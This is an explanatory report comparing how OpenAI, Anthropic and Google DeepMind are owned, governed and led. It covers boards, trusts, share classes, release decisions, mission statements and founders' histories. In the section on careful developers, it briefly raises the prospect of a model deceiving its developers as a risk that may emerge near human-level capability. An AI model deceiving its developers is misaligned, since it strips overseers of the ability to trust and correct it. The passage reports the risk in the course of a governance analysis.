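# OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared: people, missions and governance

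## What are the three companies, and what does governing one involve?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, which means that they train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of general capability. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models used across Google's services. OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies based in San Francisco. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, whose parent company is Alphabet.

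The three companies state similar aims. OpenAI's *Our structure* says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though the companies define it differently and there is no agreed test for when one of them has built it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, says its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Google DeepMind's website says "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". Because these aims are so similar, much depends on who can hold each company to them.

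The most important decision for that purpose is whether to put a new model into use. External deployment is release to customers or the public, sometimes starting with a few selected users. Internal deployment is use inside the company, often before any customer sees the model. Internal deployment is easy to overlook and increasingly important, and a safety rule that applies only at launch doesn't cover it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, credits part of the company's recent progress to AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug newer ones, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

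### Directors, shares and votes

A board of directors is the small group with final legal authority over a company. Directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest commitments, and leave daily business to the executives. They have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary American business corporation such as Alphabet, they owe that duty to the corporation and its stockholders.

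Alphabet's board could still hold back a dangerous model and defend the delay as protecting the company's long-term value, because courts rarely second-guess directors who inform themselves, have no personal stake and act in good faith. The delay would be harder to defend if the board announced that it was giving up stockholders' money for the good of humanity. Jeff Dean left his post as Google's chief scientist in August 2026 to start a public benefit corporation. He said that working outside a public company gives a team room for choices that are not purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

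A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business has been one since October 2025. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* rated Anthropic's PBC status "a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation", but the comparison is lopsided because OpenAI has both.

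The form requires a company to balance its purpose against profit, not to put the purpose first, and few people can enforce even that. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only stockholders can sue over the balancing. They must hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, in a company with listed shares, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic now has listed shares, so $2 million is enough there. OpenAI does not, so its stockholders need 2%, which would be worth about $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation reported in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Someone who is harmed by a model but owns no shares cannot bring this kind of claim against either company.

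A share carries two rights, a claim on the company's value and a vote, and a company can separate them by issuing different classes of shares. In a company with 100 shares of equal value, where 10 carry ten votes each and 90 carry one, the holders of the 10 shares own a tenth of the value but cast 100 of the 190 votes, almost 53%. Alphabet works roughly this way. A class of shares with ten votes each has long given Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, slightly more than half the votes. Anthropic has gone further, with a single share that carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and no claim on the company's value.

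Neither of these arrangements takes control away from people with money in the company, but control by a nonprofit is meant to. A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors owe their duty to its charitable mission, and a state's attorney general polices them, rather than stockholders. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit of this kind, appoints all the directors of OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group, though it held 26% of the Group when the company reorganised in October 2025.

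Anthropic uses a purpose trust instead. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a stated purpose and has no such beneficiaries. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value but lets the trustees elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, which removes the usual motive for bad decisions, but there are also no beneficiaries to take them to court.

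### The companies in December 2026

| Company | Legal form | Chief executive or head | Who elects the board | Main economic owners | Shares listed? | Flagship model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC (OpenAI Group) under a nonprofit (OpenAI Foundation) | Sam Altman, chief executive | The Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors | Microsoft about 27%, the Foundation 26%, employees and other investors 47% (October 2025) | No; Altman has ruled out 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
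| Anthropic | PBC | Dario Amodei, chief executive | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; stockholders elect the rest, and the co-founders' company has 50.1% of that vote | Co-founders, employees, business partners including Amazon and Google, other investors, public stockholders | Yes, on Nasdaq as ANT | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google DeepMind | Unit of Google, within Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president, under Sundar Pichai | Alphabet's stockholders elect Alphabet's board | Alphabet's stockholders | Yes, through Alphabet, on Nasdaq as GOOGL and GOOG | Gemini 4 Carbon |

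OpenAI's ownership figures are the oldest entries and are probably out of date, because each sale of new shares reduces the percentage held by every existing shareholder who does not buy. The $11 billion round that Deutscher reported in November 2026 amounts to just under 1% of the company by itself.

OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for a share sale in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Such a filing starts the regulator's review but does not commit the company to going public. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and pointed to the work that safety and alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend) would require, according to Ma's *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (2026). Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*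 that the new window was in 2027.

Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its economic ownership is now spreading fast. Dina (2026) noted in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day, and Revell (2026), in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, expected index funds to bring the stock into ordinary Americans' retirement accounts over time. But control is not spreading with ownership, because even someone who bought every voting share on the market would have fewer votes than the co-founders' company.

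Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was Google DeepMind's chief executive until August 2026. He is now the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. The title "chair" may mislead, since he does not preside over a board that outside stockholders elect. The press often calls Kavukcuoglu Google DeepMind's chief, but Google's *Featured authors* page lists him as a senior vice president.

"Flagship" is a loose term when companies release models every few weeks. Google sells several Gemini 4 models, and Carbon is the one for the hardest reasoning, according to *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

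### One release, followed upwards

When a company trains a model stronger than any it sells, its employees may start using it to write code before it is released. Safety staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into computers. They follow the company's safety framework, its published rules for these tests and for what must happen after the results. A bad result can stop the release, at least temporarily, because the framework may call for stronger safeguards first. But executives usually make the final decision, with safety staff advising them. A researcher who disagrees can object, resign or go to the press, but the launch can still go ahead.

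Executives are the people most likely to stop a release, because they hear of problems early and need nobody's permission to wait. They also face the consequences of a delay most directly. Nolan reported that Alphabet's shares fell by around 5% on the day Google announced its leadership changes in August 2026, when Google's next flagship was already months behind a June target. Altman and Amodei are the most senior executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. At Google DeepMind, Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, the chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, who could overrule a launch or a delay.

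The next check is the board, whose directors can tell a chief executive to hold a model back and can dismiss one who refuses. In practice, they depend on someone bringing them the problem, and they meet far less often than engineers finish models. At OpenAI, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety across the whole organisation and can require a halt to a release under agreements that OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a member of the Foundation's board but not the Group's, whose meetings he attends without a vote. Anthropic's board has no majority that answers to investors, which should make it easier to order a costly delay. Alphabet's directors oversee a vast business in which Google DeepMind is one unit, so they would presumably consider a single model only if Pichai or a board committee raised it.

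The people who choose a company's board have only indirect power over a model's release. They would have to replace directors, who would then have to overrule or replace the chief executive, and by then the model might have been on sale for months. The OpenAI Foundation can replace the Group's directors at any time, but the two boards were nearly the same when the new structure began. Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the Group's board, and a second was due to leave it within a year, so an appeal from the Group's board to the Foundation's would go mostly to the same people. Anthropic's trustees are a separate body and can generally remove the directors they elect. At Alphabet, Page and Brin can decide a contested election of directors if they vote together, whatever the other stockholders want.

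Governments can intervene in all three companies, though mostly after the fact. State attorneys general have particular power over OpenAI because of its nonprofit; *OpenAI completed restructuring* reports that negotiations with two of them, and with the lawyers and bankers involved, took 18 months. Courts can issue orders against any company. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. In the United States, Axios reported months before Anthropic's listing that an expected executive order could require companies to share new models with the government before release. That requirement would give officials advance warning but not the power to block the release.

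Internal deployment bypasses much of this chain. The same executives and directors have authority over it, but there is no launch date by which anyone must ask them to approve it, and outsiders may not know the model exists.

### Powers on paper and powers in use

Everything in that chain is a formal power, meaning that a charter, contract or statute allows somebody to act. Showing that somebody has used such a power requires evidence of an event, such as an identifiable person or committee removing a director or delaying a release.

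Job titles can mislead in the same way. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little, because Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. If so, anyone relying on the organisation chart in July would have named the wrong person as in charge of releases. Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced the change jointly in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, so the announcement does not establish whether Pichai used his authority over the unit or Hassabis asked to step down. Similarly, when Altman postponed OpenAI's listing, he gave safety as a reason, which is evidence of his stated priorities as chief executive but not that the Foundation or its safety committee made him wait.

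A board can also have the power to make a decision but be unable to make it last. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the right to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

A safety committee's power is harder to judge if the committee has never halted a release. Its members may be too weak or too trusting to try. Or executives may hold back risky models because they expect the committee to object, in which case the committee has influence that the record doesn't show. Distinguishing these explanations requires meeting minutes, testimony from people who were in the room, or a case in which the committee and the executives openly disagreed.

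## Why was each company founded, and what does it now say it is for?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis liked to describe their plan in two steps. The first was to solve intelligence, which meant building programs that could learn many different tasks for themselves, and the second was to use it to solve everything else. They trained their early systems on games, where a score shows whether the program is improving, and planned to turn to science once the methods worked. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best-known result of the second step. Safety was not part of the slogan, although Legg had already written about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people.

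Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which gave OpenAI's founders a reason to start a rival. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people would almost certainly build advanced AI anyway, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI's announcement that December (OpenAI, 2015) didn't mention Google, but similarly argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could "prioritize a good outcome for all over its own self-interest".

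The founders made OpenAI a nonprofit so that it would not need to earn a return. They planned to encourage researchers to publish their work, and to share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, of which OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. But in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for its models, and Microsoft initially invested $1 billion, according to Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University.

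In 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, a page of principles for carrying out its mission. The Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power", and warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. OpenAI also said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". That is hard to reconcile with its statement that it would count its mission as fulfilled if somebody else built beneficial AGI with its help.

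### The promise to stop competing

The Charter contains an unusual promise that follows from the second position. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The reasoning is that a leader with a rival close behind could lose its lead by spending six months on extra tests, but would have time for them if the rival dropped out and lent its staff and computers. This works best with two projects, because with three or more, the leader still has to worry about whoever is now second.

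OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger for the promise, but said it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. It did not say who would estimate the chance, whose values the other project would have to share, or how OpenAI would judge a competitor's safety work from outside. "Stop competing" could mean only ending the training of new models, or also taking ChatGPT off the market. The other project would also have to want the help, and Google DeepMind might not welcome OpenAI's engineers. Competition authorities might object to two of the largest developers working together.

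The words "before we do" probably give OpenAI its easiest way to avoid the commitment to help another project, because a company that expects to reach AGI first never has to help anyone. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

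The promise survived that restructuring, at least on paper. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI Group "will publish" the Charter, which the memorandum describes as setting out "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain takes this as a duty to adopt the Charter, though OpenAI could answer that its only duty is to keep the Charter published online. The campaign's reading seems better, because "will use" describes future conduct and the Attorney General relied on OpenAI's statements when he agreed not to object. Even under that reading, OpenAI would still decide whether the trigger had been met.

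The Charter also has less protection than the mission. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission in its certificate of incorporation, and the Foundation must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before approving the change. The memorandum has no matching requirement for changes to the Charter.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI's work: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It left out the Charter's promise to stop and assist. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in September with the promise in it, and OpenAI had given little indication of how it regarded the obligation. Still, in its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named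 the five new principles as the ones that guide its work, a role the Charter used to have.

Altman expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is the closest thing to a replacement for the old promise, but it doesn't specify what would trigger the collaboration or require OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on the mission whether the old promise still holds and how it has prepared to keep it.

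### The split that produced Anthropic

On December 29, 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. Earlier that year, OpenAI had launched its first commercial product, a service that let other companies build on its models. OpenAI said Amodei and a few colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. In a statement quoted in the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Altman said he looked forward to "a collaborative relationship with them for years to come".

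Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the founders started the company because they thought AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions and were not confident that it would go well. They wanted an institution that could both work with large models and put safety first. The essay doesn't accuse OpenAI of failing at this, but the founders probably wouldn't have left OpenAI if they had thought it was already such an institution. Amodei has since said in interviews that the group believed models would keep getting better as they got bigger, but that size alone would not make them safe. He has also said that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

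A less tidy account appeared in 2026, based on Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. The version republished by To Vima traces the tension to 2016 and a group house in San Francisco where Amodei lived with his sister Daniela, later also a co-founder of Anthropic. Hvylya's *Shouting matches and power plays* retells an incident in which Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. When another executive denied knowing anything about it, Altman denied having made the accusation, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

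The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* says Hagey found plenty of evidence of a real disagreement over safety, along with personal slights, power struggles and a feeling of being overlooked, particularly between Amodei and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. These explanations are compatible, because for researchers who think a powerful technology could go badly wrong, whether they trust the person in charge is a safety question. Memories of the quarrels are less reliable than the documents, and by 2026 the people remembering them worked for two companies competing for the same customers and investors. The official accounts are also incomplete, since OpenAI's mentions no disagreement and Anthropic's leaves out the personal quarrels.

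OpenAI predicted that the new project would focus less on products, which was true of Anthropic for about two years. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

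### What has changed in the wording

American nonprofits must describe their mission in a public tax form each year. The description has some legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation still deserves its exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared OpenAI's forms for 2016 to 2024.

| Form for | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
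|---|---|
| 2016 | Aimed to benefit "humanity as a whole" without needing a financial return, to help the world build safe AI, and to share its plans openly |
| 2018 | Dropped the part about sharing plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Replaced "digital intelligence" with "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; undertook to develop and deploy safe AI itself |
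| 2022 | Added "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaced everything with one sentence: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

The last change attracted the most attention. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) described "safely" in its headline as a core value that OpenAI had finally removed. Willison's comparison shows six versions, and therefore five changes. Ebrahim, who noticed the deletion while reviewing the form, argued that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety and that it will be hard to hold directors accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it.

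The deletion looks less dramatic given that "safely" was in the mission on only two years' forms, 2022 and 2023. OpenAI had also used almost the same sentence as the replacement in its Charter since 2018. Under the California memorandum, directors of OpenAI Group may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Ebrahim is still right about the broader point, because every form from 2016 to 2023 mentioned safe AI in some way and the 2024 form doesn't. The same edit removed the claim to be free of any need for a financial return, which by then was hard to reconcile with billions of dollars from investors.

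OpenAI's founding announcement has changed in an odder way. Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) copied the text on the day, and in that copy the founders wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. The copy now on OpenAI's website, still dated 2015, has "as possible" and no "safely". Somebody may only have been tidying up a clumsy phrase, but "safely" was a real qualification, because it allowed that some AI might be too dangerous to hand out.

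OpenAI's current plans are much more commercial than those of 2015. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, named three goals: to build an automated AI researcher, to accelerate the economy, and to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. They described OpenAI as entering its third phase, after a first of pure research and a second in which it learned to make products. OpenAI has wanted to spread AI widely throughout, but it now expects to do so by selling a service, whereas in 2015 it planned to publish papers and code.

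Anthropic has changed its stated purpose only once, early on. Willison (2026) compared certificates of incorporation that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from the state of Delaware. In 2021 Anthropic's stated public benefit was to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates replaced this phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic kept that purpose in the prospectus it filed in October 2026. The newer phrase gives more weight to the distant future, but both are so broad that it is hard to think of a decision that would be allowed under only one of them.

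The prospectus differs more from Anthropic's earlier writing in its tone and business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The tone alone is weak evidence of a change, since companies write these documents with lawyers, for investors. The plan is better evidence. On Mowshowitz's reading, it centers on having AI improve AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. In 2023, the company had written that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

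Google DeepMind now says its purpose is to "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", which drops both halves of its original slogan, solving intelligence and using it to solve everything else. Hassabis still holds both aims. When he handed over the daily running of the unit in August 2026, he wrote that he had worked towards AGI his whole life and now felt it was "close at hand", as reported in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role*. He also repeated his view that the most important use of AI should be to improve human health. He gave no date or test for AGI and did not claim that Google had built it. He added that it was critical to "collectively get the next steps right" and assured staff that Google had everything it needed to lead.

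### The case for careful developers at the frontier

All three companies build AI despite having warned that it could do enormous harm. Anthropic has defended this choice at the greatest length. It believes that powerful AI is probably coming whether or not any one company takes part, and argues that safety research needs the most capable models. Some of the worst problems, such as a model that deceives its developers, might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method that works today changes as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

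The last step in Anthropic's argument is that a company can quickly put a good safety method into a product that millions of people use, whereas a university could publish the method but might have no way of getting it into such a product. The company may also influence its competitors. Amodei has described this as a race to the top, in which one developer's good practice puts pressure on the others to match it.

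One objection to founding a more careful AI company is that every new entrant speeds up the race. The history of these companies supports it. Altman wanted an alternative to Google and DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI, so there are now three large competitors instead of one. The people with the best safety credentials also did some of the most important work on capabilities. *Core views on AI safety* says that members of Anthropic's founding team developed scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power, and then led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. Those results showed the rest of the field that it was worth spending money on data and computing power.

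In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on that essay, Matuschak similarly complained that the company had written nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom stand to gain from going faster, or about how its actions would affect other developers. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) goes further and argues that all three companies end up resolving tensions in favour of financial interest, because training and running AI costs so much that they must keep investors happy. That is too strong a claim about all three, since Anthropic gave up a chance to be first when it held Claude back in 2022, though it was then a small company with little revenue to lose. The State of AI reported that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in 2026 and accused the two of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

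Defenders usually reply that without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have carried on, perhaps a little more slowly, and with fewer safety researchers working on the best models. This was a good argument in 2021, when Anthropic was a small group with no product. It gets weaker as a company takes the lead, because competitors then have to keep up with it. Any developer can also make the same argument about its rivals, including a careless one that believes it is careful, so making it doesn't show that a company is careful.

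The research argument also has a gap. It shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not that they need to own a company that sells them. In principle, they could get access through a government laboratory or agreements with existing developers. Anthropic's supporters can point out that nobody was offering such access on a large scale in 2021, and that the models soon became too expensive to train without customers. Both points are fair, but in making them, supporters concede much of what Lévesque says about money.

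There is some evidence for a race to the top. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within the next nine months. Governments were asking for such documents during the same period, however, so Anthropic's example can't fully explain the other two. The value of all this depends on how many months of warning have been lost to the extra competition and how much safer the resulting models are than the ones that would have existed without it, and nobody has measured either well.

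In its 2023 essay, Anthropic also described what it would do if safety turned out to be close to unsolvable. It would collect the evidence and sound the alarm, and perhaps work to halt AI progress in the meantime. It wrote that it should act as though this might be the situation until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. But the essay does not specify what result would lead the company to sound the alarm, or who inside the company would have to accept that result.

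Altman's answer to the race is to spread the technology. He has written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is to share it broadly so that no one has the ring, Euronews reported. But a billion people with access to ChatGPT still have no control over what OpenAI trains next. Altman seems to accept this, since *Our principles* also calls for democratic processes to make the key decisions about AI.

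OpenAI and Anthropic now both look to joint action to slow AI development. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when necessary. Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. This is reasonable because a careful developer that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. OpenAI meant to address that problem when it promised in its Charter to step aside on its own, but only for a project it trusted.

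## Who founded the companies, and who leads and oversees them now?

Some of the people who founded or now oversee OpenAI and Anthropic have worked together before. In 2016, six researchers wrote one of the first agendas for practical AI safety research. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later co-founded Anthropic. A third, John Schulman, had just co-founded OpenAI, and a fourth, Paul Christiano, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

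### The founding groups

DeepMind's founders had the most unusual mix of backgrounds. Hassabis was a chess prodigy who helped design the video game Theme Park as a teenager, studied computer science at Cambridge and ran his own games studio. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he studied how the brain uses memory to imagine new situations. Legg had written his doctoral thesis in Switzerland on how to define and measure machine intelligence. Suleyman, who was not a scientist, had left Oxford to help set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims, and later worked on public policy and conflict resolution.

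OpenAI began with a larger group, in which money and business experience mattered more. Its 2015 announcement named eleven people. Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, and Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, were co-chairs. Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, came from Google and had helped build the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. Most of the others were young machine-learning researchers and engineers.

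Anthropic's seven co-founders all left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information. Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish had trained as physicists. Tom Brown, an engineer, had led much of the work on GPT-3. Olah, who has no university degree, studied what happens inside neural networks. Jack Clark had been a technology journalist before he ran OpenAI's policy work, and Daniela Amodei had managed people and teams.

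Ben Mann could be called an eighth co-founder. He helped develop GPT-3, left OpenAI with the same group and has been part of Anthropic since it began. But Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that a footnote in Anthropic's prospectus leaves him out of the co-founders' company that holds the controlling share. A spokesperson said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder". Dario Amodei was already giving the number of founders as seven in 2024, before the share sale.

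All seven of Anthropic's founders are still there. Hassabis remains at Google DeepMind, and Legg was still its chief AGI scientist at the start of 2026, but Suleyman left Google in 2022 and later joined Microsoft. OpenAI has kept the smallest proportion of its founders. Altman and Brockman still run it, and Wojciech Zaremba now directs the OpenAI Foundation's grants for preparing society for the risks of advanced AI, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). Almost all the rest have left. Anthropic is the youngest of the three companies, which explains some of the difference. Its founders had also worked together for years before they started it, whereas several of OpenAI's barely knew one another.

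### The people in charge

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made his career in start-ups. He dropped out of Stanford to found Loopt, a location-sharing phone app, and ran Y Combinator from 2014 to 2019. He owns no shares in OpenAI, which removes the most obvious reason for him to put its profits before its mission. But Inside Philanthropy reported that his fortune is in some 400 other companies. That creates a different conflict of interest, because OpenAI can do business with companies he partly owns.

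Brockman, OpenAI's president, is now the most powerful executive after Altman. He lost most of his management duties in 2019 and took a leave of absence in 2024, according to *Керівники OpenAI звільняються з компанії* (Сизов, 2026). But by August 2026 the product and infrastructure teams reported to him. His role grew while more than a dozen executives left their posts. Fidji Simo, previously second to Altman, became a part-time adviser after a chronic illness worsened, according to *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* (Stanciuc, 2026). Jill Hazelbaker, formerly Uber's president, took charge of corporate affairs in November and also reports to Brockman, according to *‘Most profound shift of our lifetime’* (Constantin, 2026).

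Dario Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, where he studied how groups of nerve cells work together, and did AI research at Baidu and Google before he joined OpenAI in 2016. His sister, Daniela Amodei, studied literature, worked in politics and at Stripe, and led safety and policy teams at OpenAI. She is now Anthropic's president and chairs its board, according to Anthropic's prospectus, so she leads the body that supervises her brother, the chief executive. Bret Taylor, an independent director, chairs both of OpenAI's boards. Alphabet also has an independent chair, the computer scientist John Hennessy.

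Kavukcuoglu is much less well known than the man he replaced. He was born in Turkey and studied at New York University under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. At DeepMind he started the deep learning team and led the work on DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, and WaveNet, which generates speech. He moved to California the year before his promotion and is the only one of Gemini's original joint leaders still at Google, according to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026). Hassabis, who shared a 2024 Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company.

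Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai, who rose by managing products. Pichai studied metallurgy in India, then materials science and business in the United States, and joined Google in 2004. He ran the Chrome browser and later Android before becoming chief executive of Google in 2015 and of Alphabet in 2019.

Scientists run Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and an entrepreneur runs OpenAI. This difference is easy to overstate, because a chief executive who has done research can understand a technical warning without help but may also be more confident about dismissing it. Google DeepMind's chief executive also reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose background is in product management.

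### Counting the overseers

The count below includes each director or trustee in only one group. Executives of the company concerned go under business, whatever they did before. Anyone else whose research has mainly been about making AI safe or robust goes under AI safety. The rest go under the field they have worked in longest, with venture capitalists in finance and company lawyers in business.

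| Body | Seats filled | Business | Finance | Government and national security | Academic science | AI safety | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (after September 2026 appointment) | 11 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI Group (same date) | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's board (October 2026) | 6 of 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic's trustees (November 2026) | 4 of 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
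| Alphabet (elected June 2025) | 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The OpenAI figures count the eight Foundation directors the company listed in June 2026 and the three it has announced since. Alphabet's row uses the oldest data and may be out of date. Everyone on the Group's board also sits on the Foundation's, so the table covers 31 different people. Of these, 22 come from business or finance and two from AI safety.

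A few people could fit in other categories. Zico Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, so classifying people by employer would make him an academic scientist and leave Christiano as the only AI safety specialist on any of these bodies. Ben Bernanke is famous for chairing the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, but he spent more than two decades as an academic economist. Sue Desmond-Hellmann is listed under business because she spent years developing cancer drugs at Genentech, but she has also been an oncologist, a university chancellor and head of the Gates Foundation.

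**OpenAI.** Taylor was co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce and now runs an AI start-up, Sierra. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora and is the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. Nicole Seligman, a litigator, was Sony's general counsel. Adebayo Ogunlesi founded an infrastructure investment firm, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, ran the National Security Agency. In July 2026, OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both men had worked at Goldman Sachs, Vince for 26 years, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨OpenAI董事局添兩名金融界巨頭*.

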